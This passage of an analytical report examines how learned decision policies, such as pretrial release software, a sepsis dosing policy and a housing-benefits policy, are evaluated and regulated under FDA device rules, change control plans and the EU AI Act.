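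Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using differences between judges. Some judges release many more defendants than others, although chance largely determines which judge hears which case. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to appear, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 fail to appear. The software then selects the ten people it considers riskiest among the lenient judge's 90 to be jailed. The records show what those ten did. If seven of them failed to appear, jailing all ten would leave 80 people released and 11 failures, three fewer than under the strict judge.

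This comparison doesn't require outcomes for jailed defendants, because the software only jails people whom a judge released. For the same reason, it can't show what would happen if the software released someone whom even the most lenient judges would jail. The main reported gains come from simulations that rerank all defendants, so they depend on estimated outcomes for people who were in jail.

Judges may also have legitimate aims besides preventing missed court dates. The UChicago Crime Lab (2024) re-examined the New York data using a method by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that allows for private information and different preferences. Rambachan's own study of 758,027 decisions found that at least 32% of judges made choices inconsistent with rational decision-making under the method's assumptions, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?*. This supports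 the view that many judges make avoidable mistakes, but it doesn't show that they would make fewer with the software's advice.

### A randomised test of a different tool

Kosuke Imai and colleagues tested how such advice affected judges in Dane County, Wisconsin. They used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a fixed scoring formula, rather than the software that Kleinberg and colleagues trained. The PSA produces three risk scores, which a second formula combines with local policy to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, a promise to return that requires no upfront payment. The researchers randomised whether the judge saw the PSA's recommendation in each case.

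*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reported from preliminary data that the formula's recommendations had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' later behaviour. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) found that the recommendations did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that the formula alone would generally have done worse than the judge, with or without the recommendations. This last finding is less direct because the trial had no group in which the formula decided alone. The analysts had to infer its results from cases decided by a judge, and selective labels again limited what they could learn.

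The trial tested a simpler tool, in another court system, as advice that a judge could ignore, whereas the New York simulations let the software decide. It therefore doesn't refute the New York estimate, but it does show why a simulated gain can't be assumed to carry over to an advisory product. Even excellent predictions will have little effect if judges rarely change their decisions.

Researchers have since used the trial's data to design new rules. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) looks for a recommendation rule that would, with high probability, do better than the existing one. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from a newer randomised trial of the PSA in Utah and applies generative AI to the written statements that justified each arrest, to account for information that ordinary data fields omit. These estimates are more reliable than those from ordinary court records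 because the advice was randomised, but any new rule would still need its own trial.

### How much weight the cases can bear

Too few trials have been completed to calculate how often retrospective claims about learned policies turn out to be right. The trials also measured different outcomes, from glucose to missed phone messages, and compared the policies with different alternatives, from no intervention to senior specialists. The results are good evidence that learned policies can work in practice, but much weaker evidence that retrospective estimates get the size of the benefit right. No trial has confirmed a mortality gain like those estimated for sepsis.

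The published cases are probably more favourable than the full set. Zhao warns that the field learns little when failed rollouts go unpublished. Suppose ten teams test policies and three succeed. If all three successful teams publish but only two of the other seven do, readers will see a 60% success rate when the true rate is 30%. The ARMMAN studies are valuable partly because their developers published two disappointing results and investigated the cause.

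The agreement found for drug trials can't supply the missing evidence, because those trials tested established treatments, not policies that software had selected for their high scores. A sponsor who wants to use a retrospective estimate in place of a trial would need examples of similar policies, evaluated in the same way, whose estimates later proved accurate, and no such examples exist for sepsis dosing.

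## FDA review and predetermined change control plans

How much a sponsor must prove under US law depends on whether its software counts as a medical device and, if it does, on which of three routes to market it takes. Not every device needs a randomised trial before it goes on sale.

### Three routes to market

Whether software counts as a medical device depends on its purpose. Code that calculates doses is a research tool while its developers only use it to study old records, but it becomes a device once a company offers it for treating patients. The route through FDA review depends on the device's risk and whether a similar device is already on sale.

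| Route | When it applies | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) notification | A comparable device, called the predicate, is already legally on sale | The new device has the same intended use, is at least as safe and effective, and has no technical differences that raise new kinds of safety question |
| De Novo request | The device is of a new kind, with low to moderate risk | General rules, plus any special controls written for this kind of device, give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective |
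| Premarket approval (PMA) | The device is in the highest risk class | The device's own evidence, usually including clinical studies, gives reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective |

The sepsis policy would probably have no predicate device. In 2024 the FDA granted a De Novo request for the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, but recommending vasopressor doses is a different intended use. The FDA could grant a De Novo request for the policy if it thought special controls could manage the risk. Otherwise the policy would need premarket approval.

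Insulin controllers have used both routes. In 2016 the FDA gave premarket approval to the MiniMed 670G, the first pump system to adjust background insulin automatically, after a three-month study of about 120 people with no randomised comparison group. The controller that grew out of the Virginia research, which was tested in a 168-person randomised trial, went through De Novo in 2019. The FDA therefore accepted the weaker study design under premarket approval, which is formally the stricter route. It can do this because federal rules recognise many kinds of valid scientific evidence, from controlled trials to well-documented case histories, and reviewers decide what a particular device needs.

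A study without a comparison group is less misleading for type 1 diabetes managed at home than for sepsis. Type 1 diabetes doesn't go away by itself, and each person's earlier glucose readings give some idea of what would have happened without the device. Patients with septic shock often recover or die within days, so their earlier condition can't be used this way.

If the FDA granted the first De Novo request for a dosing policy, competitors could use that policy as a predicate and file a 510(k). But two sepsis policies might have the same intended use, the same inputs and similar estimated values, yet recommend different doses for the same patient. Similarity to the first policy would then be weak evidence that the second policy's doses are safe. The FDA could address this by requiring clinical data on each new policy as a special control.

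*FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that only three of 1,357 authorised AI devices had evaluations based on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. According to Clinical Research News' *Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices* (2026), the analysis came from MIT Critical Data, which shares the MIMIC hospital records. The lack of outcome evaluations is less concerning for the many devices that help doctors read scans, because makers can check those readings against biopsies or expert opinion. A dosing policy can't be checked this way because there is no comparable correct answer.

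Some doctors think the FDA is too rigid. In *The FDA's AI Double-Talk*, Dreyer and Hillis (2026) criticize the agency for defending its current system against a petition that called the system mismatched to newer AI. They may be right about the delays, but trials of patient outcomes can't be the main cause if so few devices have had one. The FDA has since invited comments on a discussion paper about generative AI devices.

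### Decision support that escapes review

Since 2016, US law has excluded some clinical decision-support software from the definition of a device. To be excluded, software must meet all four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets. The sepsis policy would fail at least two of them, so it would be a device.

| To escape regulation, the software must | The sepsis policy |
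|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images, signals or patterns | Probably fails, because it uses repeated vital signs, and the FDA treats hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings as a pattern |
| Work from medical information, such as test results and guidelines | Passes in part |
| Support a health professional's judgement without giving a specific directive | Fails if it recommends one dose |
| Let the professional independently review the basis for its advice | Fails, because the decision is urgent |

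For the last criterion, the FDA reasons that people rely more on automated advice when they have no time to consider anything else. It therefore doesn't accept that a doctor making a critical, time-sensitive decision can check the software properly. The guidance also lists a sepsis alarm as an example of a device.

The 2026 version relaxed the third criterion. The FDA now says it won't enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This change wouldn't help the sepsis policy even if its decisions were less urgent, because doctors disagree about fluid and vasopressor doses and a developer can hardly claim that only one dose is appropriate.

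Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA treats these single-recommendation products as devices that it chooses not to regulate, so it could decide to regulate them later. They also note that the agency made the change without seeking public comment, and question whether it put innovation ahead of patient safety. The earlier version also had critics, who argued that some of its conditions had no clear basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

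A developer could avoid review by changing the product. The guidance describes software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and recommends several options for intravenous fluids. The FDA doesn't regard this software as a device if doctors can check the basis for the options. A sepsis company could therefore drop the four-hourly doses and offer a daily list of fluids for stable patients. That product would be much less dangerous, so the FDA's boundary works reasonably well in this case.

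It works less well for slow decisions with serious consequences. One of the FDA's examples of unregulated software ranks treatment options for arthritis by priority. Matsson and colleagues' policy for rheumatoid arthritis could take nearly the same form, and its decisions are neither urgent nor hard for a doctor to follow. If the developers explained their data and methods clearly enough, they might be able to offer it to doctors without the FDA reviewing whether it improves on current care.

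In the FDA's examples, whether software is regulated as a device can depend on what it discloses to the doctor. Software that ranks chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies can avoid regulation if it provides the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. Software that ranks depression treatments in a similar way is a device if it omits this information. Disclosure helps when doctors can judge the evidence, as they can with a trial report, but it helps less with an off-policy estimate because few doctors would know to ask for its effective sample size.

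The exclusion covers only software for health professionals. A program that tells a patient how much insulin to inject is a device even if a doctor could use the same calculation without FDA review.

### Tools that hospitals build for themselves

A hospital can also train a policy on its own records and use it on its own wards without selling it, but the legal position is unclear. *Bridging the gap*, a viewpoint in *The Lancet Digital Health*, argues that health systems know some of their decision-support software falls under FDA oversight, but that ambiguous rules and light enforcement let existing practice continue.

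Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has proposed that Congress write separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Gottlieb thinks the government should neither regulate these systems as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated, and that three experts supported his plan. Gottlieb had earlier warned, in AEI's *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*, that adding an AI function to an electronic record system could make the whole system a device subject to review.

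By contrast, UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* recommends one approach to oversight whether a record-system vendor, an AI company or a researcher built the tool. It adds that hospitals currently can't compare basic facts about the dozens of sepsis models on sale, such as which measurements each one uses.

There is a reasonable case for treating hospital-built policies differently from those built by companies, because the records come from the same wards where the policy will run, so the patients and equipment match. The developers can also ask the doctors why they chose a particular dose. But one hospital has far fewer records than a large database, which makes rare injuries harder to detect, and confounding is as much of a problem as it is for a company. The developers may also be colleagues of the people who decide whether to use the policy.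 Separate rules could sensibly require less paperwork, but they would still need to require someone outside the project to judge the evidence before the policy changes a patient's dose.

### What a change plan contains

Once a policy is on the market, its maker will probably want to retrain it. A significant change to a device normally needs a new submission. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, lets the FDA approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The section applies to every type of device, and a plan is optional. The FDA's August 2025 guidance for AI devices covers all three marketing routes. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the general guidance for other devices was still a draft when the agency listed it among its priorities for 2026.

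A plan has three parts. The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the maker intends to make. The FDA recommends including only a few, each of which the maker can test. The description must also state whether updates will be automatic or manual, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The agency gives three kinds of change that may be suitable:

- better performance after retraining on new data from the intended patients
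- new sources of input, such as a different make of monitor that measures the same signal
- some changes in use, such as a version for a particular group within the authorised population.

All of these must keep the device within its intended use.

The *modification protocol* explains how the maker will carry out and test each change. It has four components, and the right-hand column below gives examples of what a sepsis company might have to decide for each.

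| Component | For the sepsis policy |
|---|---|
| Data management | Which hospitals supply records, how staff check that a recorded dose was given, and which patients the developers keep aside for testing |
| Retraining | What triggers it, which parts of the model can change and which stay fixed |
| Performance evaluation | The outcome, the statistical method and the result a new version must achieve |
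| Update procedures | How hospitals receive the new version, what doctors are told, and how the company monitors it afterwards |

The *impact assessment* describes the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of unintended bias. It compares the unmodified device with versions that each include a single change, then considers how the changes affect one another and the combined effect of all of them. Changes that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Suppose one update lets the sepsis policy recommend more fluid and another makes it wait longer before requesting a new lactate test. Each might be acceptable alone, but together they could let fluid build up for hours before anyone noticed.

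The maker can release an update and document it in its own quality records if the plan listed the change and the maker followed the planned methods and met the planned performance targets. Otherwise, it must assess the change under the ordinary rules, which will usually mean a new submission.

The FDA illustrates this with an imaging system that highlights possible cancers while a doctor examines a patient. The system comes packaged with an imaging drug, and its plan allows faster processing as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above a set level. After retraining, the software runs 20% faster and its accuracy is statistically equivalent to the original's, so the maker can release it. The maker then wants another version for use with a different dosing regimen of the drug. The plan doesn't cover this change, which could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so it needs a new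 submission.

To show that performance is "statistically equivalent," the plan should state how large a loss of accuracy would be acceptable and use enough cases to rule out anything larger. Finding no significant difference is not enough. If the software detects 90 of 100 test lesions, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity extends about six percentage points either side of 90%, so a test of that size could easily miss a fall of four points.

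### Why a plan gives no route to first use

The FDA can authorise a change control plan only as part of authorising a device. The original version must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker can't get a weak sepsis policy onto the market by promising that later versions will be better. If the FDA and the maker can't agree on a plan, the maker can withdraw it and the FDA may still authorise the device. A policy that no hospital has used on patients would still need evidence for its marketing submission, and any trial to gather that evidence would fall under the investigational device rules.

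The FDA explained in its webinar on the guidance that a company using a device with a plan as its predicate must compare its product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, a new product could reach the market by resembling an update that no reviewer had seen.

Changing the plan itself generally requires a new marketing submission. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes and how the maker will test them and tell users about them. It also recommends updating the labelling to describe changes already made. These disclosures would let a hospital find out which version of a policy it was using, but wouldn't necessarily let outside researchers check the test results.

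In 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator agreed on five principles for predetermined change control plans. Under these principles, a plan should have narrow limits, reflect the level of risk, rest on evidence, be transparent to users and cover the product's whole life. The principles don't set numerical standards, so they don't specify how much evidence a retrained dosing policy would need.

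### Applying a plan to the sepsis policy

Suppose the FDA has authorised the sepsis policy after a successful trial, and its maker proposes several changes. The FDA would decide case by case, but its likely treatment of each change follows from the rules above.

| Proposed change | Could a plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Retrain on new patients from similar intensive-care units | Probably, if the inputs and the range of permitted doses stay the same |
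| Accept readings from a new brand of monitor | Probably, after tests showing that the readings are comparable |
| Change the reward from survival to avoiding kidney failure | Probably not, because the policy would have a different clinical aim |
| Recommend vasopressin as well | Almost certainly not, because the authorised use would not include dosing that drug |
| Update itself automatically | Possibly, with strict limits and a test before each release |

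Changing the reward is less clear-cut if it affects only how the company trains the policy. For example, the company might add a small reward for stable blood pressure but still judge each version by 90-day survival. A plan could perhaps allow this if it named the new reward in advance. It shouldn't let the company try any reward it likes, since the stroke study showed how much an estimated gain can depend on the choice of reward.

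Even simple retraining is much harder to test for a dosing policy than for a lesion detector. The detector's maker can keep a set of images with known diagnoses and run every new version on them. The sepsis company can keep a set of patient records, but it knows only what happened after the doses those patients received. Suppose doctors followed the authorised version exactly, and the retrained version recommends a different dose at 5% of decisions. If each patient has 18 decisions and the differences fall at random, about 40% of patients would get the same doses from both versions throughout. Their records show how the unchanged doses worked, but the new records contain no outcomes for the changed doses, which are the reason for the update.

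A plan could reduce the risk by limiting how far each new version can depart from the previous one. But if each version can change 5% of doses relative to the one before it, ten updates could change up to half of all doses. The limit should therefore apply to the total change since the version the FDA authorised. Once the policy reached that limit, the manufacturer would need to file a new submission with new clinical evidence.

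Automatic updating makes the problem worse because nobody checks the new doses before patients receive them. Local updating, in which each hospital's version learns from its own patients, also leaves little data on each version. If a hospital treats 120 patients in a year with its version and none has a dosing injury, the rule of three still allows an injury rate as high as 1 in 40. With 40 hospitals there would be 40 versions, and pooling their results would estimate the average injury rate across versions rather than the rate for the version a particular ward uses. Releasing a single version manually is slower, but it is the only arrangement that existing evidence about dosing policies comes close to supporting.

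### Retraining on data the policy has shaped

The company's new records will differ from its old ones because the policy will have influenced treatment. In the Chinese insulin trial, doctors accepted almost every recommendation. If doctors treating septic shock did the same, almost all the treatments in the new records would soon be ones the policy had recommended.

Suppose doctors treat 1,000 similar patients a year. Before the policy was introduced, they gave half of these patients a low dose of fluid and the other half a high dose. The policy recommends the low dose, and doctors follow it 99% of the time.

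| | Patients given the low dose | Patients given the high dose | Uncertainty about survival on the high dose, if 80% survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 500 | 500 | About 3.5 percentage points either way |
| With the policy | 990 | 10 | About 25 percentage points either way |

If the low dose was a mistake, it could take decades to detect that from the new records. The ten patients who got the high dose probably aren't typical either, because their doctors had a reason to reject the software's advice. Retraining on these records can make the policy look increasingly well supported only because so few patients have received the alternative.

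Keeping a policy close to what doctors usually do also stops working as a safeguard once they follow the software, because the recorded doses then include the policy's earlier recommendations. A rule that keeps the new version close to those doses mostly keeps it close to the old version, including any errors.

Prediction models can also fail when they are retrained on patients whose treatment they influenced. For example, an alarm might identify 100 patients who have a 40% risk of death without early treatment. Doctors treat them early, and only 20 die. If the company retrains the model on these patients without allowing for the early treatment, the model will estimate the risk for similar patients at 20%. A hospital that sets the alarm to go off at 30% will then stop treating such patients early, and 40 in 100 will die. The data used to learn a dosing policy include the treatment as well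 as the outcome, so retraining the policy could in principle avoid this mistake, but only if enough similar patients went without early treatment.

In sepsis data, it is already hard to separate a patient's condition from a doctor's response to it. UC San Diego describes a sepsis model used by several health systems that performed poorly, apparently because it relied on orders for intravenous antibiotics. A doctor who orders those already suspects an infection. If software prompts the order, a new model trained on the resulting records may learn from the earlier model's predictions.

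A change plan could address much of this in its data management section. For every decision, the company should record which version was running, what it recommended, whether the doctor saw the recommendation and what the patient received. It could ask doctors to enter their intended dose before the recommendation appears, at least for a sample of decisions. This would preserve some evidence of independent judgement, but it would slow urgent care, and the doses entered by doctors who had used the software for years might still reflect its past recommendations.

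Deliberately varying the dose would be more informative. If doctors considered both doses acceptable and the hospital assigned the high dose at random to 100 of the 1,000 patients, the uncertainty in the table would fall from 25 percentage points to about eight. But assigning treatments at random is research on patients, so it would need ethics review and, in most cases, consent, even with a PCCP.

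Some hospitals could instead continue without the software and serve as a comparison. This avoids randomising individual patients, but the hospitals may differ in other ways, and their patients would go without a treatment that a trial had already found beneficial. Comparing hospitals is easier to justify when testing a new version, because the comparison hospitals keep the authorised one. A company that can't arrange any comparison could still use a change control plan for changes it can test directly, such as compatibility with a new monitor, while leaving the doses as they were in the trial.

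## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

In the United States, the FDA decides whether a company may sell the sepsis policy. In the EU, which has no equivalent agency, the *provider* must show before launch that the system meets the legal requirements, a process the law calls a conformity assessment. The provider is whoever puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name. Some providers carry out the assessment alone, while others must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for the work. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, which allows the system to be sold throughout the EU.

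The AI Act of 2024 sets these rules for AI. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, the law bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and classifies uses that could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights as high-risk. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed much of it. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the full text with the changes marked.

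The Act treats regulated products, such as the sepsis policy, differently from other sensitive uses of AI. For comparison, suppose a company trains a second policy on a city's old case files to recommend whether to grant, reduce or stop a family's housing benefit.

### Why both policies are high-risk

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I, and those laws require a third party to assess the product. The sepsis policy meets both conditions. Software that recommends treatment is a medical device under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which Annex I lists. The MDR puts such software in class III, its highest risk class, if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm, and a third party called a notified body must assess class III devices before sale.

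A policy that a hospital builds for its own wards might not count as high-risk, even though the patients would receive the same doses. The MDR lets health institutions make devices for their own patients without a notified body, under conditions such as having no suitable product to buy, so the policy might not meet the second condition of Article 6(1).

The benefits policy is high-risk because Annex III lists AI that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare a file for someone else to assess. But the exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as their finances or behaviour. A policy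 that recommends stopping a family's benefit almost certainly involves profiling.

Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. They must write down their reasons and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments removed the summary of those reasons from the registration, but the entry still includes the exemption claimed, and authorities can ask for the full assessment.

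### What Articles 9 to 15 require

Every high-risk system must meet the same seven groups of requirements. The last two columns list examples of issues that each provider would probably have to address.

| Article | Requirement | Sepsis policy | Benefits policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9. Risk management | Find foreseeable risks, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Fluid overload; doctors who accept every dose | Wrongful refusals that lead to eviction |
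| 10. Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for bias and gaps | Unrecorded reasons for past doses | Little information about families after a refusal |
| 11. Documentation | Describe the design, what the system optimises and how the provider tested it | The reward and the value estimates | The definition of a correct decision |
| 12. Records | Log events automatically | The version running and the dose it recommended | The version running and its recommendation |
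| 13. Information for users | State the system's accuracy, limits and known risks | Patient groups with few records | Unusual households |
| 14. Human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | A doctor can refuse a dose | A caseworker can reject a refusal |
| 15. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level and declare it | Late laboratory results | A change in the benefit rules |

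Article 9 also requires providers to test the system before launch, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. The acceptance rule for learned policies fits this wording well, provided the sepsis company chooses its error rate and margin before testing.

Fixing the threshold in advance stops a provider from lowering it after a disappointing result. But the Act doesn't specify the metric or the threshold, and a poor choice can favor the worse policy. Suppose caseworkers decided 10,000 old claims. They granted 8,000, all correctly, and refused 2,000, including 400 they should have granted. A policy that copies every decision agrees with the records 100% of the time, but would wrongly refuse about 400 of the next 10,000 similar claims. A policy that makes no mistakes agrees with the records only 96% of the time, so it would fail a 98% agreement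 requirement that the copying policy passes.

The provider would have some trouble defending that metric. Its documentation must explain why the chosen metrics are appropriate and include test logs and signed test reports. A competent reviewer could spot the problem from these, but a reviewer may never see the documentation.

The Act's emphasis on accuracy suits the benefits policy better than the sepsis policy. Eligibility rules often give a claim one right answer, which experienced caseworkers can work out from the file, whereas nobody can tell from a patient's record which dose would have saved them. However, the Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a company developing a sepsis policy could reasonably test whether it improves survival. The company could also choose to report how often the policy agrees with doctors.

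Meeting Article 10's data quality requirements would not remove confounding either. Records can represent a hospital's patients perfectly and still omit what the doctors saw at the bedside. Article 10 does require providers to state their assumptions about what the data measure and to identify gaps that prevent compliance. A notified body could cite these requirements to ask for a sensitivity analysis, although the Act doesn't mention one.

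### Who checks the evidence

The provider of the benefits policy checks its own compliance. Article 43(2) prescribes this procedure, called *internal control*, for every use in Annex III except biometrics, such as face recognition. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation to see whether the policy complies, and verifies that its development process and monitoring plans match the documentation. It then signs the declaration and registers the system. The city must also register its use of the system and include a summary of its assessment of the effects on fundamental rights.

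For the sepsis policy, Article 43(3) adds the AI Act's requirements to the assessment that the MDR already demands. The notified body therefore examines both sets of requirements, and the Act gives it considerable powers:

- It can get full access to the training and test data where this is relevant to its work.
- It can ask for more evidence or more tests, and must run suitable tests itself if the provider's are unsatisfactory.
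- It can inspect the trained model if every other reasonable way of checking compliance has failed.
- It audits the provider periodically after approval.

If the training data do not meet the Act's requirements, the provider must retrain the policy before applying again. These powers would let a notified body recalculate the effective sample size or test the policy on records the provider had never seen. Whether it would do so depends on its staff's expertise, and few product certifiers have worked with off-policy evaluation. The provider also chooses the notified body and pays its fees, though it must declare that it has not made the same application to another one.

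The lawmakers relied on internal control for a practical reason. When they wrote the Act, professional certifiers had experience with product safety but little with risks to people's rights, and requiring them to approve every recruitment or benefits system could have caused long queues for little gain. Self-assessment also leaves the provider legally responsible. Authorities can demand the documentation later, and the provider must then show that the system complies. A provider that knows its system well may find faults that an outsider would miss.

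These arguments are reasonable for low-stakes systems but weaker for the benefits policy. The provider chooses the metric, sets the threshold and decides whether the policy has passed, and it earns nothing if the policy fails. Checks after launch depend on somebody noticing the harm. A family that loses its benefit may not know that software was involved, and can't see whether similar families kept theirs. If the city builds the policy itself, it judges the evidence and also saves money on every refusal.

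The rule for biometrics shows that lawmakers saw some danger in letting providers assess themselves without a standard. A biometrics provider can use internal control, a form of self-assessment, only if it follows harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. If none exist, it must go to a notified body. A provider of a benefits system can assess itself even if no standard exists. The Commission can require notified bodies for the other Annex III uses, but it must consider how well internal control is working and whether enough qualified bodies exist.

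### Evidence of an effect on people

The AI Act requires a system to perform consistently for its intended purpose and any remaining risk to be acceptable. It does not require a policy to improve on current decisions. Under Article 9, testing "may" include real-world conditions, so a provider can test entirely on old records.

The MDR requires more of the sepsis policy through its *clinical evaluation*, a continuing review of whether a device is safe, works as intended and does more good than harm.

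| | AI Act | MDR clinical evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What the maker must show | The system meets Articles 9 to 15 | The device is safe and performs as claimed, and its benefits outweigh its risks |
| Main evidence | Tests against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance | Clinical data, including outcomes that matter to patients |
| Study on people before sale | Optional | Normally required for class III |
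| After sale | A monitoring plan | Clinical follow-up and updates to the evaluation |

The MDR defines clinical data as information from the use of a device. An off-policy estimate comes from patients whom the sepsis policy never treated, so on a strict reading it is not clinical data about the policy's effects. Assessors accept tests on old records for much diagnostic software, but no equivalent test exists for a dosing policy.

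A class III device normally needs a *clinical investigation*, the MDR's term for a study on people. The main exceptions cover devices equivalent to one already on sale, so they wouldn't apply to the first sepsis dosing policy. The study must follow a scientifically sound plan that could confirm or refute the maker's claims, with enough observations to support the conclusions, but the MDR doesn't require randomisation. A notified body should still refuse a study without a comparison group, since it would be as misleading here as in an FDA submission.

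No comparable procedure exists for the benefits policy. The city's fundamental-rights assessment is a forecast of possible harm, not a measurement. The city could collect better evidence at fairly low cost by having two experienced caseworkers decide a random sample of old claims again before launch, without seeing the original decision or the policy's recommendation. Their decisions would provide a reference for judging the policy without simply repeating past mistakes.

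The city could then assign new claims at random to caseworkers with or without the policy's advice, and have an independent panel check the decisions. If caseworkers alone make mistakes in 5% of claims and the advice would lower this to 3%, the trial would need about 1,500 claims in each group. A large city might receive that many in a few weeks. It would take longer to learn whether fewer families fall behind with their rent, which matters because the city can repay a wrongly refused benefit but can't easily undo an eviction.

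### Testing on people under Article 60

Article 60 lets providers test a high-risk system in real conditions before they have completed its conformity assessment. It originally covered only Annex III uses, and the 2026 amendments extended it to medical devices and the other products in Section A of Annex I. It gives permission to test, not to sell, much like the FDA's investigational device exemption. A provider needs an approved plan and has to meet a list of conditions:

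- The market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, must approve the test and the plan. If it doesn't answer within 30 days, the provider can treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules this out.
- The test can last up to six months, with one extension of up to six months if the provider explains the need.
- Participants must give informed consent beforehand. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask for their data to be deleted.
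- Qualified people must oversee the test, and must be able to reverse and disregard the system's outputs.
- The provider must report serious incidents. It must also suspend or end the test if it can't immediately reduce the danger.

The provider is liable for damage under ordinary liability law, and inspectors can arrive unannounced. Any ethics review that other laws require still applies. These safeguards resemble clinical trial rules, but Article 60 doesn't require a comparison group, a calculated sample size or an independent committee to watch the results. Under the 30-day rule, a test could also begin before any official has studied the plan.

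The time limit suits the benefits policy because its trial could finish in months, but the consent requirement is harder to meet. A family that needs rent money may not feel free to refuse, even if the consent form says it can. Families that agree may also have simpler claims than those that decline, so the policy could perform better in the trial than it would across the whole city. The trial should assign claims at random only after families consent, so that the two groups are comparable, and the city should report how many families declined and how their claims differed.

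The only exception to the consent requirement is for law enforcement, when seeking consent would make the test impossible. The test and its outcome must then have no negative effect on the people involved. Police can therefore run a silent trial of a risk-assessment tool, but can hardly run one in which the tool changes what happens to a suspect.

Article 60 fits the sepsis policy badly. A doctor can disregard a recommended dose but cannot reverse a litre of fluid once the patient has received it. The time limit is also too short. If the 40 hospitals in the earlier example each enrolled ten patients a month for nine months, leaving three months to learn who survived, their 3,600 patients would be enough to detect a fall in mortality from 30% to about 26%. Detecting a fall to 28% would require 16,200 patients.

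The consent rules are also a problem because many patients in septic shock are unconscious. Article 61 requires consent from the participants themselves. It mentions legal representatives only as people who can receive a copy of the consent form, though Article 60 lets them withdraw a participant. The MDR's rules on clinical investigations are clearer. They let a representative consent for someone who can't, and sometimes let researchers seek consent after emergency treatment has begun. Among other conditions for delaying consent, the study must add only minimal risk compared with standard treatment, which would be difficult to argue for a new dosing policy.

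Article 60 leaves other EU laws on product testing in place, so the sepsis company would most naturally run its trial as an MDR clinical investigation. The Act is unclear on whether such a trial must also meet Article 60's conditions. The Commission should settle this before companies start planning trials around the new rules.

Article 60 could also do more to make failures public. Providers must register each test and tell the authority its final outcome, but the public can see the registration only if the provider agrees. A company could test three benefits policies and publish only the one that succeeded, so cities would not know that the other two had failed.

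### Changes planned in advance

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after launch are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A provider that retrains its policy by hand and releases each version separately can probably make planned changes without a new assessment too, because the definition covers only unplanned ones.

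The documentation must describe the planned changes, the test reports for them and the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. The user instructions must also describe the changes. This resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plan, but the two regimes differ in who must accept the plan.

| | FDA plan | AI Act: sepsis policy | AI Act: benefits policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the plan | The FDA | The notified body, as part of its assessment | The provider |
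| What happens to an unplanned change | Usually a new submission if the change is significant | A new assessment if the change is a substantial modification | A new self-assessment if the change is a substantial modification |

Under the MDR, a notified body must also approve changes to a class III device that could affect its safety or performance. Retraining that alters the sepsis policy's doses could affect both, so the AI Act's exemption would not by itself let the company release a new version.

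The benefits provider has much more freedom. It could plan to retrain every month on the latest decisions and release each version that agrees with caseworkers at least 95% of the time. Agreement would rise as caseworkers came to follow the policy, even if the policy's mistakes remained. Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. But under internal control, the provider itself decides whether its precautions are good enough.

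A sensible plan for the benefits policy would test every version on claims that caseworkers decided without seeing the policy's advice. It would also limit the policy's total change since the original assessment, as a plan for the sepsis policy should.

### Delayed duties and missing standards

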